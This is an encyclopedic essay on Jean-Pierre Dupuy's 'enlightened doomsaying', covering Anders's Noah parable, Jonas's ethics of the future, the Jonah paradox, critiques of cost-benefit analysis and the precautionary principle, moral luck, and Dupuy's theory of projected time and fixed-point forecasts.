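# Enlightened doomsaying: treating a catastrophe as fated in order to prevent it

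## The problem of warnings that are known but not believed

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*) in 2002 as a method for thinking about future disasters. He argues that people who foresee a catastrophe should treat it as being as fixed as the past, because only then will they believe in it firmly enough to prevent it. This seems contradictory, since nobody can prevent what must happen, and in much of his work on the subject Dupuy tries to resolve the contradiction.

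Dupuy, born in 1941, trained as an engineer and came to philosophy with a background in mathematics and logic. He founded a philosophical research centre at the École Polytechnique in Paris and has taught for part of each year at Stanford University for decades. In *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, his career profile on Stanford's website, he dates his work on catastrophe from 2001 and lists dangers including nuclear war, climate change, financial meltdown and runaway technologies such as synthetic biology. He says he seeks a "third position" beyond fatalism and complacency, both of which he thinks make disaster more likely. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he takes this point from the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that anyone certain that war is coming helps to bring it about, while anyone certain of peace grows careless and drifts into war.

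The founding text is *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), subtitled *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("when the impossible is certain"). The English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, appeared in 2022. Dupuy also makes the argument in several shorter English papers. He gave *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* at a Stanford conference in April 2005 and published *Living with uncertainty* with his colleague Alexei Grinbaum the same year. The most accessible of the papers is *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, which starts from a story about Noah.

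### Noah in mourning

The story comes from Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher who wrote about the great catastrophes of the twentieth century and retold the biblical flood more than once. His Noah is tired of announcing a disaster that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which by custom only a man mourning his wife or a beloved child may wear, and walks into the city. A small crowd gathers and asks who has died. He answers that many people have, and that they themselves are the dead. Amused, they ask when the catastrophe happened, and he says tomorrow. The day after tomorrow, he explains, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to remember it or mourn, so he has come to reverse time and mourn tomorrow's dead today. He then goes home, takes off the sackcloth, washes off the ashes and goes to his workshop.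 That evening a carpenter knocks at the door and offers to help him build an ark, so that the prophecy will turn out to be false. A roofer then comes to help as well, because it is raining over the mountains.

Noah has changed only the point in time from which his neighbours look at the flood. They had heard about it for years, and he has given them no new evidence. Dupuy's method uses the same change of viewpoint. People who foresee a catastrophe imagine that it has already happened and that it was always going to happen. They then look back from that point at what they are doing now, and what they see should move them to prevent the catastrophe.

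A popular summary of this idea comes from the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the breakdown of industrial society. They credit Dupuy with the advice that holding the catastrophe to be certain gives the best chance of avoiding it. Dupuy calls this absurd because certainty is a state of mind, and he is writing about inevitability, which belongs to the event. In a fixed future, whatever happens could not have failed to happen. The subtitle of his own book makes the misreading partly understandable. He also does not want every feared disaster treated as fated. *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003) describes the method as reasoning as if a possible catastrophe will necessarily occur. Dupuy adds that this rule restricts what people may call possible, since anyone who says that a disaster could happen must be ready to say that it will.

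### Knowing without believing

Dupuy thinks people fail to act on a warning because they do not believe what they know, even when they have all the knowledge they need. This would explain why the carpenter did not come sooner. A common explanation is instead that people are not yet sure of the warning. The precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay proportionate measures against grave or irreversible harm, also treats uncertainty as the obstacle.

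Dupuy's recurring example is the climate. He and Grinbaum observe that scientists had established some time before that global warming was real, yet governments, companies and ordinary people had done nothing serious about it. Large uncertainties remained, and the models put the warming by 2100 anywhere between 1.5 and 6 °C. But they point out that half of that spread came from not knowing what policies people would adopt. Dupuy concludes that uncertainty cannot explain the inaction, since it would be absurd to say that people fail to act because they do not know how they will act.

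The argument resolves only half the uncertainty, and it leaves out a rival explanation. A government may fully believe a climate forecast and still do little, because it would bear the cost of cutting emissions while the whole world shared the benefit. Inaction alone is weak evidence of disbelief. Dupuy's other example avoids this difficulty, because the people in it would have been acting to save their own lives. The writer Primo Levi, a survivor of Auschwitz, asked why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the railway platform at Birkenau. He answered with an old German adage: "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist." The horror of the extermination made it hard to believe, but the killers also worked hard to deceive their victims, so disbelief is difficult to separate from ignorance.

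An English researcher, David Fleming, offered a more general explanation, which he called the "inverse principle of risk evaluation". As Dupuy and Grinbaum report it, a community's readiness to recognise a risk seems to depend on how far it thinks that solutions exist. This reverses the expected order, in which people first believe in a danger and then look for a remedy. A town that lives off one chemical plant will find it hard to accept that the plant is poisoning its water, and harder still if nobody can suggest another source of work. Dupuy sees the same thing on the scale of a civilisation, where people deny the danger because admitting it would mean questioning everything they have learned to regard as progress. Dupuy says that Fleming had numerous examples but gives none of them, so the principle is best read as a hypothesis. It does fit the parable rather well, since Noah has a workshop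 and the carpenter comes to believe in the flood at the moment when there is an ark to build.

Dupuy, however, does not think a psychological explanation is deep enough. He believes that catastrophes have an odd relation to time, and he cites the experience of the French philosopher Henri Bergson. On 4 August 1914 Bergson learned that Germany had declared war on France. Until that day, he recalled, war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When it came he was horrified, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily so enormous an event had passed from the abstract to the concrete.

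Bergson's remarks on art suggest how an event can seem both probable and impossible. An artist, he wrote, creates the possible at the same time as the real. Nobody could have picked a symphony out of a list of possible symphonies before its composer wrote it, but once it exists, everyone agrees that it was possible all along. Dupuy extends this, with some hesitation, to works of destruction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people said that the worst horror had now become possible, as though it had not been possible before. The strangeness wore off so quickly, he notes, that less than a month later the American authorities had to remind their citizens how grave the event had been.

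This is a problem for anyone trying to prevent a disaster, because they have to believe it is possible while it still seems impossible. If they succeed, the disaster never happens, so it continues to seem impossible and their efforts look wasted. A family that replaces the wiring in an old house, for example, never sees the fire they prevented. Bergson's memory is weak evidence, since it is one man's recollection, written down after the event. But it does show that an intelligent, well-informed person can judge a catastrophe likely without being able to accept it as real, and a better estimate of its probability would not have helped Bergson.

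### The duty to foresee

For Dupuy, disbelief calls for a new method because it is culpable. He takes the reason it is culpable from Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who had studied with Anders at Marburg and remained his friend. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argued that modern technology had outgrown older systems of ethics because human beings can now set off natural processes whose effects reach far into the future. He held that such power obliges them to anticipate those effects, assess them, and choose accordingly. Jonas called the result an "ethics of the future", meaning an ethics for the sake of the future.

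People are obliged to foresee the future, but the complexity that makes the processes dangerous also makes them impossible to predict. Under the basic ethical principle that "ought" implies "can", no one has a duty to do the impossible. Dupuy accepts this as a real impasse and concludes that no adjustment within ethics will remove it. In his view, the belief that the future is unreal has to change, because there is nothing to know or to fear in a future that does not exist.

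Jonas's response was to focus on the worst case and make sure it never happens. The usual approach to uncertain outcomes is instead to compare expected values. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone owns a 400-euro bicycle and puts the chance of losing it to a thief this year at one in twenty. The expected loss is 20 euros, so a 15-euro lock that stops every thief is worth buying. According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, Jonas thought this sort of weighing becomes morally irresponsible once the stakes are high enough.

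The stakes are highest with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Neighbours can take in a family whose house burns down, but no one would be left to help after a nuclear war that killed everyone. Dupuy is concerned with dangers of this size. He opens *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* with the astronomer Martin Rees, who, as Dupuy reads him, gives humankind no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century.

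Dupuy argues that people owe the duty to prevent such an end to themselves, here and now, rather than to future generations, as is usually said. If humanity destroys its future, it also destroys the meaning of its past. Noah makes this point when he tells the crowd that after the flood everything that is will never have existed. Dupuy notes that John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* bases justice on a contract between equals, could not make the contract work across time, because later generations can give nothing back to earlier ones. He also doubts that anyone can take a real personal interest in anonymous people who may never exist, and illustrates this with an astronomers' joke. A man at a lecture asks how long it will be before the sun burns the Earth to a crisp, hears "six billion years", and sighs with relief, because he thought the speaker had said six million. Dupuy probably overstates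 the indifference, since in the Stanford paper he himself appeals to his audience's care for their children, who will live to see what the adults of 2005 will not.

### The prophet who turns out to be wrong

Someone who takes up this duty and warns the public can expect little thanks. If the disaster comes, people forget the warning or even blame the person who gave it. If it does not, they laugh at the alarmist. Jonas thought the laughter deeply unjust. He wrote that a prophecy of doom is made to avert the doom, and said of alarmists whose predictions had failed, "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

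The word "may" matters in that sentence because neither a disaster that people prevented nor one that was never coming leaves a trace. Jonas's defence applies equally to the prophet who saved the city and to the crank who was wrong from the start. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warning.

The biblical Book of Jonah describes this predicament. God sends the prophet Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh, a wicked city. Jonah runs away to sea but eventually delivers the message. The people of Nineveh believe him and repent, God spares them, and Jonah is so angry that he wants to die. One classic interpretation holds that he had feared from the beginning that the city would listen and he would look like a false prophet. In the critic Terry Eagleton's *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah* (1988), Jonah also suspects that God was always too soft-hearted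 to carry out the threat and would have spared Nineveh without any warning. Jonah can therefore never find out whether his warning achieved anything, and every successful alarmist is in the same position.

Eagleton explains the oddity of such warnings with the philosopher J.L. Austin's distinction between utterances that describe a state of affairs and utterances that get something done. "Nineveh will fall" has the form of a description but works as an act, and it brings about a world in which the description is false. Dupuy named a family of paradoxes "Jonah", after both the prophet and Hans Jonas, in a passage of his book *The Mark of the Sacred* that Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) quotes.

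Jonah's announcement is a self-defeating forecast, one that becomes false because people hear it and act on it. Bison Futé, the French service that warns motorists about holiday traffic, can have the same effect. If it forecasts jams for Saturday morning and enough drivers leave on Friday instead, the road is clear on Saturday. People's reactions can also make a forecast come true, in which case it is self-fulfilling. If a rumour that petrol stations are about to run dry sends everyone out to fill their tanks, the pumps are empty by evening.

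Dupuy sees nothing paradoxical in Bison Futé. The service tells drivers what the traffic would be like if they kept to their plans, not what it will be. A prophet, however, announces the future that will actually happen. To be right, he has to account for the effect of his own words and announce a future that his listeners' reactions will help to produce, or at least will not prevent. This is easy for a prophet with good news, because people who want the promised future will work to bring it about. A prophet of doom has to find an announcement that comes true through people's reactions, as the petrol rumour does, even though its purpose is to prevent the disaster.

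## Dupuy's case against cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

Dupuy's search for a new kind of warning makes sense only if the existing methods of dealing with danger fail. European governments relied on two methods when he wrote *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. Cost-benefit analysis compares the price of a protective measure with the harm it is expected to prevent. The precautionary principle, which spread through European law in the 1990s, covers dangers that scientists suspect but have not established. Dupuy thinks the precautionary principle is cost-benefit analysis under another name, and that both fail when applied to catastrophes.

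### The wording of the law

Dupuy attacks the precautionary principle as worded in the Barnier law, which France passed in 1995 to strengthen environmental protection. Under this law, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage to the environment, provided the cost is economically acceptable. In his Stanford talk, Dupuy attributes these words to the Maastricht treaty of 1992, but the treaty names the principle without defining it. Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the wording to the French law, as do Godard and Lagadec (2003) in *Crises et précaution*. Since 2005, the French constitution has contained a similar rule, which requires public authorities to adopt "provisional and proportionate measures" (quoted in English in the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The precautionary principle*).

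Dupuy finds two incompatible ways of thinking in the Barnier text. "Proportionate" and "acceptable cost" belong to an economist's calculation, while the references to uncertainty and irreversible damage suggest that the calculation may be impossible. He asks what a measure can be proportionate to if nobody knows how bad the damage will be. The text also gives no guidance on what to do if preventing a catastrophe costs too much.

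An official French report tried to distinguish precaution from prevention by assigning known risks to prevention and "potential" risks to precaution. Dupuy recognised this as a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes had drawn independently in 1921. In their terms, people face a *risk* when they can measure its probability from observed frequencies, as an insurer does with house fires, and *uncertainty* when there are no such frequencies. In 2004 Dupuy complained that the draft of the constitutional text, with its phrase "certain risk" of damage, broke every record for conceptual confusion.

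Dupuy's more serious complaint is that decision theory had dropped Knight's distinction half a century earlier. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage redefined probability as a feature of a person's choices. Suppose someone will pay at most 30 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if a new pesticide proves harmful. That person's probability of harm is 0.3, even if nobody has tested the pesticide. Bayesians, who use Savage's definition, can therefore assign a probability to anything.

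They can also deal with an unknown probability. Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the pesticide is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would poison the local river in one year out of ten. They multiply the two figures to get 3 per cent a year, then treat the pesticide exactly like a well-studied chemical that poisons rivers in three years out of a hundred. Precaution then differs from prevention only in using rougher numbers, and Dupuy concludes that in practice the precautionary principle is only "a glorified version" of cost-benefit analysis.

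The economist Olivier Godard, who wrote the half of Godard and Lagadec that deals with precaution, largely accepts this description. He says that weighing the gravity of a danger against the cost of the measures, including the benefits people give up, is in the spirit of cost-benefit analysis, and he does not regard this as a defect. In his view, the precautionary principle adds an obligation to start before the science is settled and to consider how plausible each suspected danger is. Dupuy's charge therefore counts against the principle only if cost-benefit analysis is itself unfit for catastrophes, and Dupuy raises three objections meant to show that it is.

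### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Dupuy first argues that the uncertainty surrounding catastrophes is objective. Savage treats all uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it depends on what a person happens to know. The Barnier law does much the same by referring to the current state of science, as if more research would remove the uncertainty. Dupuy replies with the example of a die. An infinitely powerful calculator could work out from the laws of physics how the die will land, but no human being ever will, however much research we do, so he counts the uncertainty as objective. Catastrophes are even harder to predict, because each would be a singular event with no long series of earlier cases to learn from. He gives three reasons for thinking that the dangers ahead are unpredictable in this objective sense.

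Ecosystems have tipping points. A lake can absorb fertiliser from the farms around it for decades and stay clear. Past a certain load it abruptly turns green and murky, and it may not clear again when the farmers cut back, so the warning comes too late. Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish this from chaos, where small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow into large errors in the forecast. A tipping point would exist even if the measurements were perfect, and nobody can rule one out in a system that scientists have not fully described. Dupuy says that cost-benefit analysis is useless far from the threshold, where there seem to be no costs to count, and meaningless near it, because people must not cross it at any price.

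This dilemma disappears once the analyst admits not knowing where the threshold is. Suppose a lake has absorbed 60 tonnes of phosphorus a year without harm, and ecologists think the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 tonnes. New farms would earn 1 million euros and add 4 tonnes. The added phosphorus would then have a 4 in 40, or 10 per cent, chance of tipping the lake. If losing the lake would cost 50 million euros, the analysis counts an expected loss of 5 million even though there has been no warning sign, and the farms should not go ahead.

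Dupuy made a similar argument himself in *Penser les évènements extrêmes* (2010), an article for the French journal *Annales des Mines*. He points out that river floods, cyclones and financial crashes do not follow the familiar bell curve. Extreme events are still rare, but much less rare than the curve would suggest. He writes that an event's weight is its size multiplied by its probability, so an enormous catastrophe can weigh heavily on what people should expect even if it is improbable. This is the kind of expected-value calculation that he argues elsewhere fails for catastrophes.

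His next reason concerns technical systems, where small accidents early on can grow through positive feedback. For example, if a few extra buyers choose one type of plug, shops stock more of it, which attracts more buyers. The result later looks like fate, though it could easily have gone the other way. Such systems can still have probabilities. The 2010 article describes a thought experiment by the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, in which ten thousand tokens fall into a hundred cups. If the tokens fall independently, most cups get about a hundred each. If a cup attracts more tokens the more it already holds, a few cups end up with enormous piles. Nobody can predict which cups these will be, but the distribution of pile sizes follows a known law.

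Dupuy's last reason is a matter of logic. Nobody can predict today what people will first discover in 2040, because anyone who could predict the discovery would already have made it. He compares this to a financial bubble. If investors learned that the market would crash on 1 June, they would sell immediately and cause the crash then. The argument seems sound, but it rules out only a public, certain prediction of the date. An investor can still think there is a one in five chance of a crash this year and keep some savings in cash.

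The singularity of catastrophes does not trouble a Bayesian either, since Savage's probabilities never depended on frequencies. People bet on elections that will happen only once. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, shows how such probabilities can justify precaution even when the experts disagree. He builds on an example from the economist Martin Weitzman, who was arguing with his colleague William Nordhaus about how much a small chance of extreme warming should count. A homeowner can pay 200 dollars a year for a policy worth 500,000 dollars if the house burns down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the calmer adviser is right, and on that adviser's figure the policy is worth only 50 dollars a year. But the combined probability is

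0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046,

which makes the policy worth about 230 dollars. The homeowner should buy it, against the advice of the more credible expert.

Rendall adds that the reasoning works only if the possible loss is finite. If the end of humanity were infinitely bad, any option with the slightest chance of causing it would be infinitely bad too. Cutting carbon emissions might conceivably lead to a depression, then to militarist governments and then to nuclear war, so it would be no better than burning all the coal in the ground.

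A Bayesian can always supply a probability, but the decision may then depend on an almost arbitrary assumption. In the lake example, the ecologists may have had no good reason to put the upper limit for the tipping point at 100 tonnes. If they had put it at 460 tonnes, the chance of tipping the lake would be 4 in 400, the expected loss would be half a million euros, and the Bayesian answer would be to let the farms go ahead.

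Dupuy is also right that there are dangers nobody has thought of. The chemists who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930 were not aware of any open question about the ozone layer, so they could not have taken precautions to protect it. Standard logics of knowledge exclude such cases because they assume that people who do not know something are aware of not knowing it. Dupuy goes further and says that the precautionary principle refutes itself, because if the uncertainty is itself uncertain, nobody can tell whether the conditions for applying the principle hold. Godard disagrees. According to a summary in the journal Futuribles, he argues that a proportionate principle still favours balanced decisions when applied to itself. He concedes that precaution can do nothing about sheer ignorance. Enlightened doomsaying cannot do anything about it either, because it starts from a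 catastrophe that somebody has foreseen.

### The worst case as a guide

One alternative for people who distrust the numbers is to ignore them and rule out the worst case, as Jonas recommended. On Godard's reading, Jonas forbids any action that could endanger humanity's survival or its essence, whatever the benefits and however small the probability. Godard argues that nobody could follow such a rule. If no human action could lead to an apocalypse, the rule never applies. If every action could, the rule forbids everything and so gives no help in choosing. If only some actions could, people would have to identify them, but Jonas himself insists that science will never foresee all the distant effects of technology. Since people could never be certain that an action is safe, they would have to treat every action as potentially apocalyptic, and the rule would again forbid everything.

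The argument is neat, but it requires too much certainty. Jonas wrote of "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", and people can rank dangers without being sure about any of them. Rendall observes that we usually have no more reason to fear acting than to fear abstaining, whereas a well-understood mechanism connects greenhouse gases with warming. He defends Jonas's ban as a practical rule for a handful of dangers, including runaway climate change and nuclear war, because a proper cost-benefit calculation would forbid those gambles anyway. This defense preserves the rule but requires sorting dangers by how likely they are.

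Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, extends the charge of inconsistency to Dupuy and distinguishes both philosophers' positions from the precautionary principle, which calls for early but provisional and proportionate measures. He also warns that people can fall into catastrophism unintentionally when they consider only the possible damage of a new product and give every unrefuted suspicion the same weight. The earlier they look, the less they know, so more suspicions remain open and the worst of them looks worse. They then impose the harshest measures where the evidence is weakest. Godard (2026) discusses this problem again in *On the Precautionary Principle*, looking back on the French debate.

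His example is sewage sludge. Some food companies in France feared alarming their customers and stopped buying vegetables from farmers who spread treated sludge on their fields. Drying and burning the sludge instead cost about twice as much, and nobody had shown it to be safer. Godard would make measures stricter as the danger becomes more plausible. For the least plausible dangers, authorities might only monitor a substance or pay for research. They would reserve outright bans for dangers backed by strong evidence.

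Dupuy sees the same problem. In the 2010 article, he writes that nobody has proved that God is not a bloodthirsty tiger, so a precaution that covers everything unproven has no limits. He thinks the "original sin" of the precautionary principle was to start from gaps in knowledge instead of the size of the stakes. But the stakes would also be very large if God were a bloodthirsty tiger, so their size alone cannot determine which fears to take seriously. Godard's test of plausibility at least offers a way to set that fear aside.

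Strict precaution faces another, formal difficulty. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable requirements on choice. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, generalises Peterson's results. The first result concerns a rule under which people must reject whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. Suppose an energy plan carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million people and a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. A second plan carries a 1 per cent chance of the disaster and a 2 per cent chance of extinction, and is otherwise the same. Both carry a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits either. Yet anyone who thinks extinction is worse than a million deaths should choose the first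 plan. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can avoid this problem by dropping the part of the rule about equal chances.

His other result is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker rule for comparing options that each have one catastrophic outcome, about equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Under this rule, people must reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose two plans could each bring modest prosperity, great prosperity or catastrophe. The cautious plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of great prosperity, while the bold plan has a 2 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of great prosperity. If doubling the risk is enough to trigger the rule, nobody may choose the bold plan, however great the prosperity. Stewart proves that the rule is inconsistent with accepting even one trade-off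 of this kind. The contradiction is fairly obvious, since the rule forbids all such trade-offs, but it shows what people must give up to follow the rule.

Critics had objected that Peterson's theorems do not apply to the cases for which people want precaution. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem said that Peterson assumed everyone can compare catastrophes with ordinary losses on a single scale. The philosopher Daniel Steel doubted that anyone could say how much extra risk of catastrophe exactly offsets a given benefit. Stewart's versions of the theorems need neither assumption, and they hold even if people cannot say which of many events is more likely. These versions count against an absolute ban of Jonas's type. They do not apply to the Barnier law, because proportion and acceptable cost are trade-offs.

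Stewart also describes a rule that keeps some precaution and works fairly well for the lake. The ecologists keep every estimate they cannot exclude, here a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of tipping the lake. They first discard any option that is not best on at least one estimate. At 10 per cent the new farms would lose 4 million euros on average, so leaving the lake alone is better. At 1 per cent the farms would gain half a million, so both options remain. The ecologists then compare the worst expected result of each option, which is a loss of 4 million for the farms and no loss for leaving the lake alone, so they leave it alone. With only one estimate, the rule would reduce to ordinary expected value. Such rules bring Knight's distinction back into decision theory, and versions of them were in print well before Dupuy wrote that the theory no longer used it. Deep uncertainty is a good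 reason to distrust a single exact probability, but people can still use calculation to decide what to do about a possible catastrophe.

### The urn, the driver and the painter

Dupuy's second objection is that probability cannot express how people judge an action once they know how it turned out. He asks his audience to imagine an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third are white. A player has to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random, which is then put back before the next draw. The player should guess black every time. This wins two times out of three, while guessing white a third of the time to match the urn wins only five times out of nine. When a white ball comes out, the player's guess was wrong, but learning this does not change the fact that black was the right guess to make.

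Dupuy argues that moral judgement depends partly on how an action turns out, which philosophers call moral luck. A man drives home knowing that he has drunk too much, brakes late at a red light and skids across the pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child there, both the law and his own conscience will judge him far more harshly than if the crossing is empty, although he drove in exactly the same way. Even a sober and careful driver who killed a child would feel the difference.

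The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the harder case of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to paint masterpieces. Williams thought that only success could justify the painter, and that nobody, not even the painter, can know beforehand whether he will succeed. Dupuy sees humanity in the same position, because only the outcome will justify or condemn its choice to develop technology as it has. We cannot know the outcome now, but we can know that we will be judged by it, and we can try to ensure that our descendants never have to say "too late". In another 2010 article with the same title, subtitled *Dialectique du pessimisme et de l'optimisme*, Dupuy says that such retrospective judgement is a scandal for any ethics that only weighs costs and benefits.

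Dupuy describes a real feature of moral life, but it does not help anyone choose. When the driver picks up his keys, he does not know whether a child will be on the crossing. His reason to take a taxi is the probability that one will be. He can even count the guilt he might feel among the possible harms. Dupuy would probably call this reductive, as he does the idea that the painter is placing a bet, but he offers the driver no other way to decide. The appeal to descendants also fails in the worst case, since extinction would leave nobody to say "too late".

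Moral luck would also excuse reckless people whose gambles succeed, and Dupuy himself refuses to excuse nuclear deterrence in this way. In his *Annales des Mines* article he mocks the belief that deterrence kept the peace during the Cold War. He compares those who hold it to a man who throws powder from a train to keep elephants away and takes their absence as proof that it works. He prefers the explanation of Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, who said that "we lucked out". Dupuy counts twenty-five or thirty occasions on which the world came very close to destruction. If he is right, deterrence was a terrible policy even though no nuclear war occurred, and he is judging it by its risks, as a statistician judges a bet on the urn.

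### Disbelief

Dupuy's most important objection, in his view, is that the precautionary principle addresses scientific uncertainty, when the real problem is that people do not believe what they know. He says uncertainty is at most an alibi. Before the precautionary principle, governments waited for each catastrophe to occur and then acted, as though only the event itself could prove that it was possible.

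Dupuy's claim that there is hardly any uncertainty is in tension with his first objection, that the uncertainty is too deep for any research to remove. He can perhaps reconcile the two by distinguishing whether a disaster will happen from when it will happen and what form it will take. In the *Annales des Mines* article, he writes that the financial crisis that began in 2007 took almost everyone by surprise, but that nobody should have been surprised that there would be a surprise.

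In the same article, Dupuy suggests that good calculation may even encourage disbelief. He borrows a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor in thick fog, on a body of water that could be a pond or an ocean. The longer he has sailed without seeing land, the larger the water probably is, and the further he should expect to sail still. Suppose that crossings that last longer than any given time last twice that time on average. After 10 days the sailor should expect 10 more, and after 30 days, 30 more. He will be most confident that he has far to go just before the shore appears, much as investors are most cheerful just before a bubble bursts.

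Dupuy concludes that people should be most on their guard when they have most reason for optimism, because the end is probably near. The mathematics does not support this, since on the same assumption the chance of reaching the shore within the next day falls from about 17 per cent after 10 days to about 6 per cent after 30. The damage when the end comes may grow, however, because a longer boom can leave more people in debt. That is a good reason for caution, but it again involves multiplying a probability by a loss.

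The last of the three objections holds up best, because a better calculation does not answer it. Officials may work out the right measures against a flood, only for the town council to put them off year after year because none of its members can picture the high street under water. The objection casts doubt only on whether cost-benefit precaution can move people to act, and it can still be used to choose measures. Even that doubt has limits, because people do take precautions against disasters they don't regard as certain. As Rendall remarks, nobody believes that her house will burn down next year, yet most people think it sensible to insure it. But they are paying a small premium against a familiar danger, and many have a mortgage lender who requires it. The dangers that concern Dupuy have no precedent, and preventing them would cost far more.

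## Treating the future as fixed

Dupuy blames disbelief in catastrophes on a mistaken view of time. Most people assume they are free to act in more than one way, and they infer that the future does not exist yet. On this view, "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false today, because John could still change his mind. Dupuy calls this inference a fallacy, because it may already be true that John will pay, even if he does so of his own free will. Dupuy proposes a different theory of time, in which a future disaster is as real as a past one.

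### Two pictures of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time *occurring time*. It is shaped like a tree, with a fixed past as the trunk and a fork wherever events could go more than one way. If engineers find a crack in a dam and repair it, the dam does not burst, but it will always be true that it could have burst. That possibility made the repair worth making. Prevention keeps the world off the branch where the disaster happens, and a warning describes that branch.

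*Projected time* has the shape of a loop, and its future is fixed. Dupuy concludes that any event that belongs to neither the present nor the future is impossible. The repaired dam never bursts, so in projected time it never could have burst, and the engineers were guarding against a danger that did not exist. If the dam had been going to burst, no repair could have saved it. Dupuy accepts that prevention therefore has no place in projected time, so he has to find another form of prudence.

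An old version of this idea comes from the Greek logician Diodorus Cronus, who held that only what is true or will be true is possible. In *de Fato*, a dialogue on fate from 44 BC, Cicero contrasts this with the view of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who said that a jewel can be broken even if nobody ever breaks it. Most people would agree with Chrysippus. A museum keeps a jewel behind glass because someone could break it. Dupuy is closer to Diodorus, though he says he had to find a new solution to Diodorus's argument to work out projected time.

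### The loop

A forecast in projected time must still be correct after people hear it and react to it. Their reactions produce what happens, and this must match the future that the forecaster announced. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this requirement the closure condition, and a forecast that meets it is a *fixed point* of the loop between forecast and reaction.

A radio station might forecast how many people will visit a small beach on Sunday. If it announces 1,000, many listeners stay home to avoid the crowd and only 400 come. If it announces 400, people expect plenty of room and 700 come. If it announces 600, 600 come, so 600 is the fixed point. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper that applies the idea to quantum physics, describes such an outcome as "immune to its prediction", because people who know it in advance still bring it about.

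Dupuy and Grinbaum think the usual methods of looking ahead neglect this loop. Simple forecasting treats a society like a physical system, as though publishing the forecast had no effect on it. The scenario method, which grew out of the Frenchman Gaston Berger's work in the 1950s, sets out several possible futures and leaves people to choose among them. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that its users still look at the system from outside and ignore that a published prediction can fulfil itself. This is a fair complaint about common practice, but an analyst can include the public's reaction in a scenario. The radio station can also work out the figure of 600 while believing that the future is entirely open. The loop is useful for thinking about forecasts, but it does not show that the future is fixed.

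Dupuy's best example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, who headed the national planning commission from 1959 to 1966. Officials, employers and unions met to agree on where the economy was heading, but the plan did not bind private firms. The economist Roger Guesnerie, whom Dupuy quotes, wrote that the planners wanted a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to welcome and "sufficiently credible to trigger the actions" that would bring it about.

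The plan might show demand for steel rising by a third. A steelmaker will not build a new furnace without customers, and a carmaker will not build a new factory without steel. If both believe the plan, both build, and demand rises as announced. A forecast of stagnation might also have come true, because neither firm would have built anything. The loop can have more than one fixed point, and the planners help everyone reach the better one by announcing it.

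Guesnerie's sentence describes what the planners hoped to do, and it is hard to tell how far they succeeded. The French state also steered investment through cheap credit and publicly owned companies, and most of western Europe grew quickly in those years without a plan like Massé's. Still, the example shows that a forecast can both describe the future and help produce it. But most of the participants wanted the future that the plan forecast, an advantage that a prophet of doom lacks.

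### Causing and depending

Dupuy separates causation from *counterfactual dependence*, so the loop does not require the future to change the past. One fact depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different, whether or not the other caused it. Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, gives an example from his desk in Ankara. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, because nobody can travel that fast. His earlier position therefore depends counterfactually on his present one, although his present position did not cause it.

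Causation can also occur without counterfactual dependence. Two boys throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second arrives. The first stone caused the damage, but the window would have broken anyway.

Dupuy and Grinbaum write that in projected time, the future is fixed and the past depends counterfactually on it, while causes still run from past to future. If 650 people had come to the beach on Sunday, a station that never made mistakes would have announced 650 on Saturday. Saturday's broadcast therefore depends counterfactually on Sunday's crowd, even though the crowd did not cause it. In the game theory paper *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) claim only that if a person were to choose differently, a perfect predictor would have foreseen it. They insist that nobody changes the past. The idea came out of Newcomb's problem, a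 puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted.

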